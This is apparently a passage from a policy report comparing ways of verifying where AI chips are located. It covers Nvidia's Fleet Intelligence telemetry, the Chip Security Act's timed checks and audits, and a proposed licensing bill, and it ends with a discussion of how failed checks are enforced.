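Nvidia's position has changed since the Act first appeared. In 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That December, Nvidia confirmed that it was developing software, which customers could choose to install, that could indicate the country in which a chip was operating. In a statement quoted by TRT World, Nvidia said the software would help data centre operators monitor the "health, integrity and inventory" of their GPUs. An official said it would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers.

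Nvidia now calls the service Fleet Intelligence and provides it free to owners and operators of its data-centre GPUs. It describes the service as a way to keep the GPUs efficient and reliable. An agent, which is a program on the host computer, sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, those readings include utilisation, memory bandwidth, power draw, temperature, errors and the state of the NVLink connections. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can check what it collects.

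The readings cover much more than location, and several are similar to those Rahman and Tajdari used to separate training from other work. Nvidia does not present the service as a way to classify workloads, but a customer that wants to keep its activities private has to consider what these readings might reveal, as well as whether Nvidia knows which country it is in.

Attestation covers at least the GPU's identity and firmware. daily.dev's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*, a summary of Nvidia's launch announcement, lists only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations as supporting this check. The list omits the H100, although the earlier demonstration showed that H100s could take part in timed checks.

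Accounts differ on whether the chip also signs the other readings. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, a Vietnamese article based on reporting by The Register, says the whole package, including power, temperature and network delay, is signed with the GPU's built-in certificate. Nvidia's description and the Converge Digest article mention cryptographic checks only for the integrity of the GPU and its firmware. If the other readings have no such protection, an owner who controls the host computer might be able to change them before they reach Nvidia.

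The delay is safer from this kind of interference if Nvidia's server measures it and the GPU includes a fresh signature in its reply. The server then uses the delay to calculate the area where the GPU could be. The GPU signs only its reply because it cannot independently determine its location.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. Nvidia's stated aim is to help "combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool will verify the identity and location of chips for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

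The change matters because smugglers wouldn't install an optional tool, so it does little to stop them. If the tool is compulsory, a customer whose chips never appear in the system looks suspicious. But the requirement applies to only one kind of customer. Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, which is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count.

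Nvidia also has the conflict of interest that CSET warned about. It sells the chips, runs the servers that check them and would lose revenue if it cut off a large customer. If the Act passes, the Commerce Department might accept Fleet Intelligence as a company's chip security mechanism. Government audits would reduce the conflict, and having an independent operator run the landmark servers would reduce it further.

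### When a check fails

The clearest difference between these arrangements is what happens after a chip answers too slowly, gives an invalid signature or doesn't answer at all.

| Arrangement | What someone observes | What the chip signs | What happens if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Network delay and readings such as power and temperature | Evidence of its identity and firmware | No announced penalty; an audit could find the problem |
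| Chip Security Act, timed check | Network delay to a trusted landmark | Its reply to the landmark | Possibly a report to BIS, followed by an investigation |
| Chip Security Act, audit or company assurance | An inspector's count or a company's records | Nothing | Possibly a report to BIS, followed by an investigation |
| Foster's planned licensing bill | Whether the chip has a valid licence | Not yet specified | The chip could not connect |

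Nvidia is the least clear about enforcement. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties or enforcement procedure for customers that don't comply. Nvidia could refuse to sell them more chips, but nothing in its announcement suggests that the software would disable the chips they already have.

Under the June amendment, the final regulations could require a report to BIS when a check could not rule out that a chip had gone to a country of concern, or when there was evidence of tampering. The regulations would have to allow reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism before a report was due. Anyone who broke the rules could face the penalties in existing export-control law, but the chip itself would keep running.

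That delay helps a real smuggler, whose chips could keep working in China for years after BIS receives the report. A licence check at startup would stop those chips from working, unless the smuggler managed to remove it.

It would also make errors much more harmful. Suppose a damaged undersea cable forces traffic from a data centre in Johor onto a longer route, and replies from all 10,000 of its GPUs take 40 milliseconds instead of 5. If a slow reply only leads to a report, the operator can explain the fault while its customers continue to work. If a geofence disables the GPUs because they appear to have moved, the operator loses 240,000 chip-hours for every day the cable stays broken.
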